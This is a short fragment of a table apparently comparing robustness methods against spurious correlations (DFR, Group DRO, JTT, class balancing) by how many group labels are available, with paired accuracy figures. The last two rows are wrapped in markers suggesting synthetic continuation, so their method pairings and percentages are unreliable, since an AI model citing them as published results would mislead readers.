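| Held-out labels, under about 100 in the smallest group | Last-layer retraining with balanced classes, using the labels to reject poor models | SELF | – |
| Held-out labels, about 100 or more in the smallest group | DFR | Tuned ERM and class balancing | 92.9% / 88.3% |
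| Held-out labels, for tuning only | Class-balanced batches | Automatic Feature Reweighting, then JTT | 86.1% / 82.9% |
| Every training and validation example | Group DRO | Group-balanced sampling and DFR | 91.4% / 88.9% |
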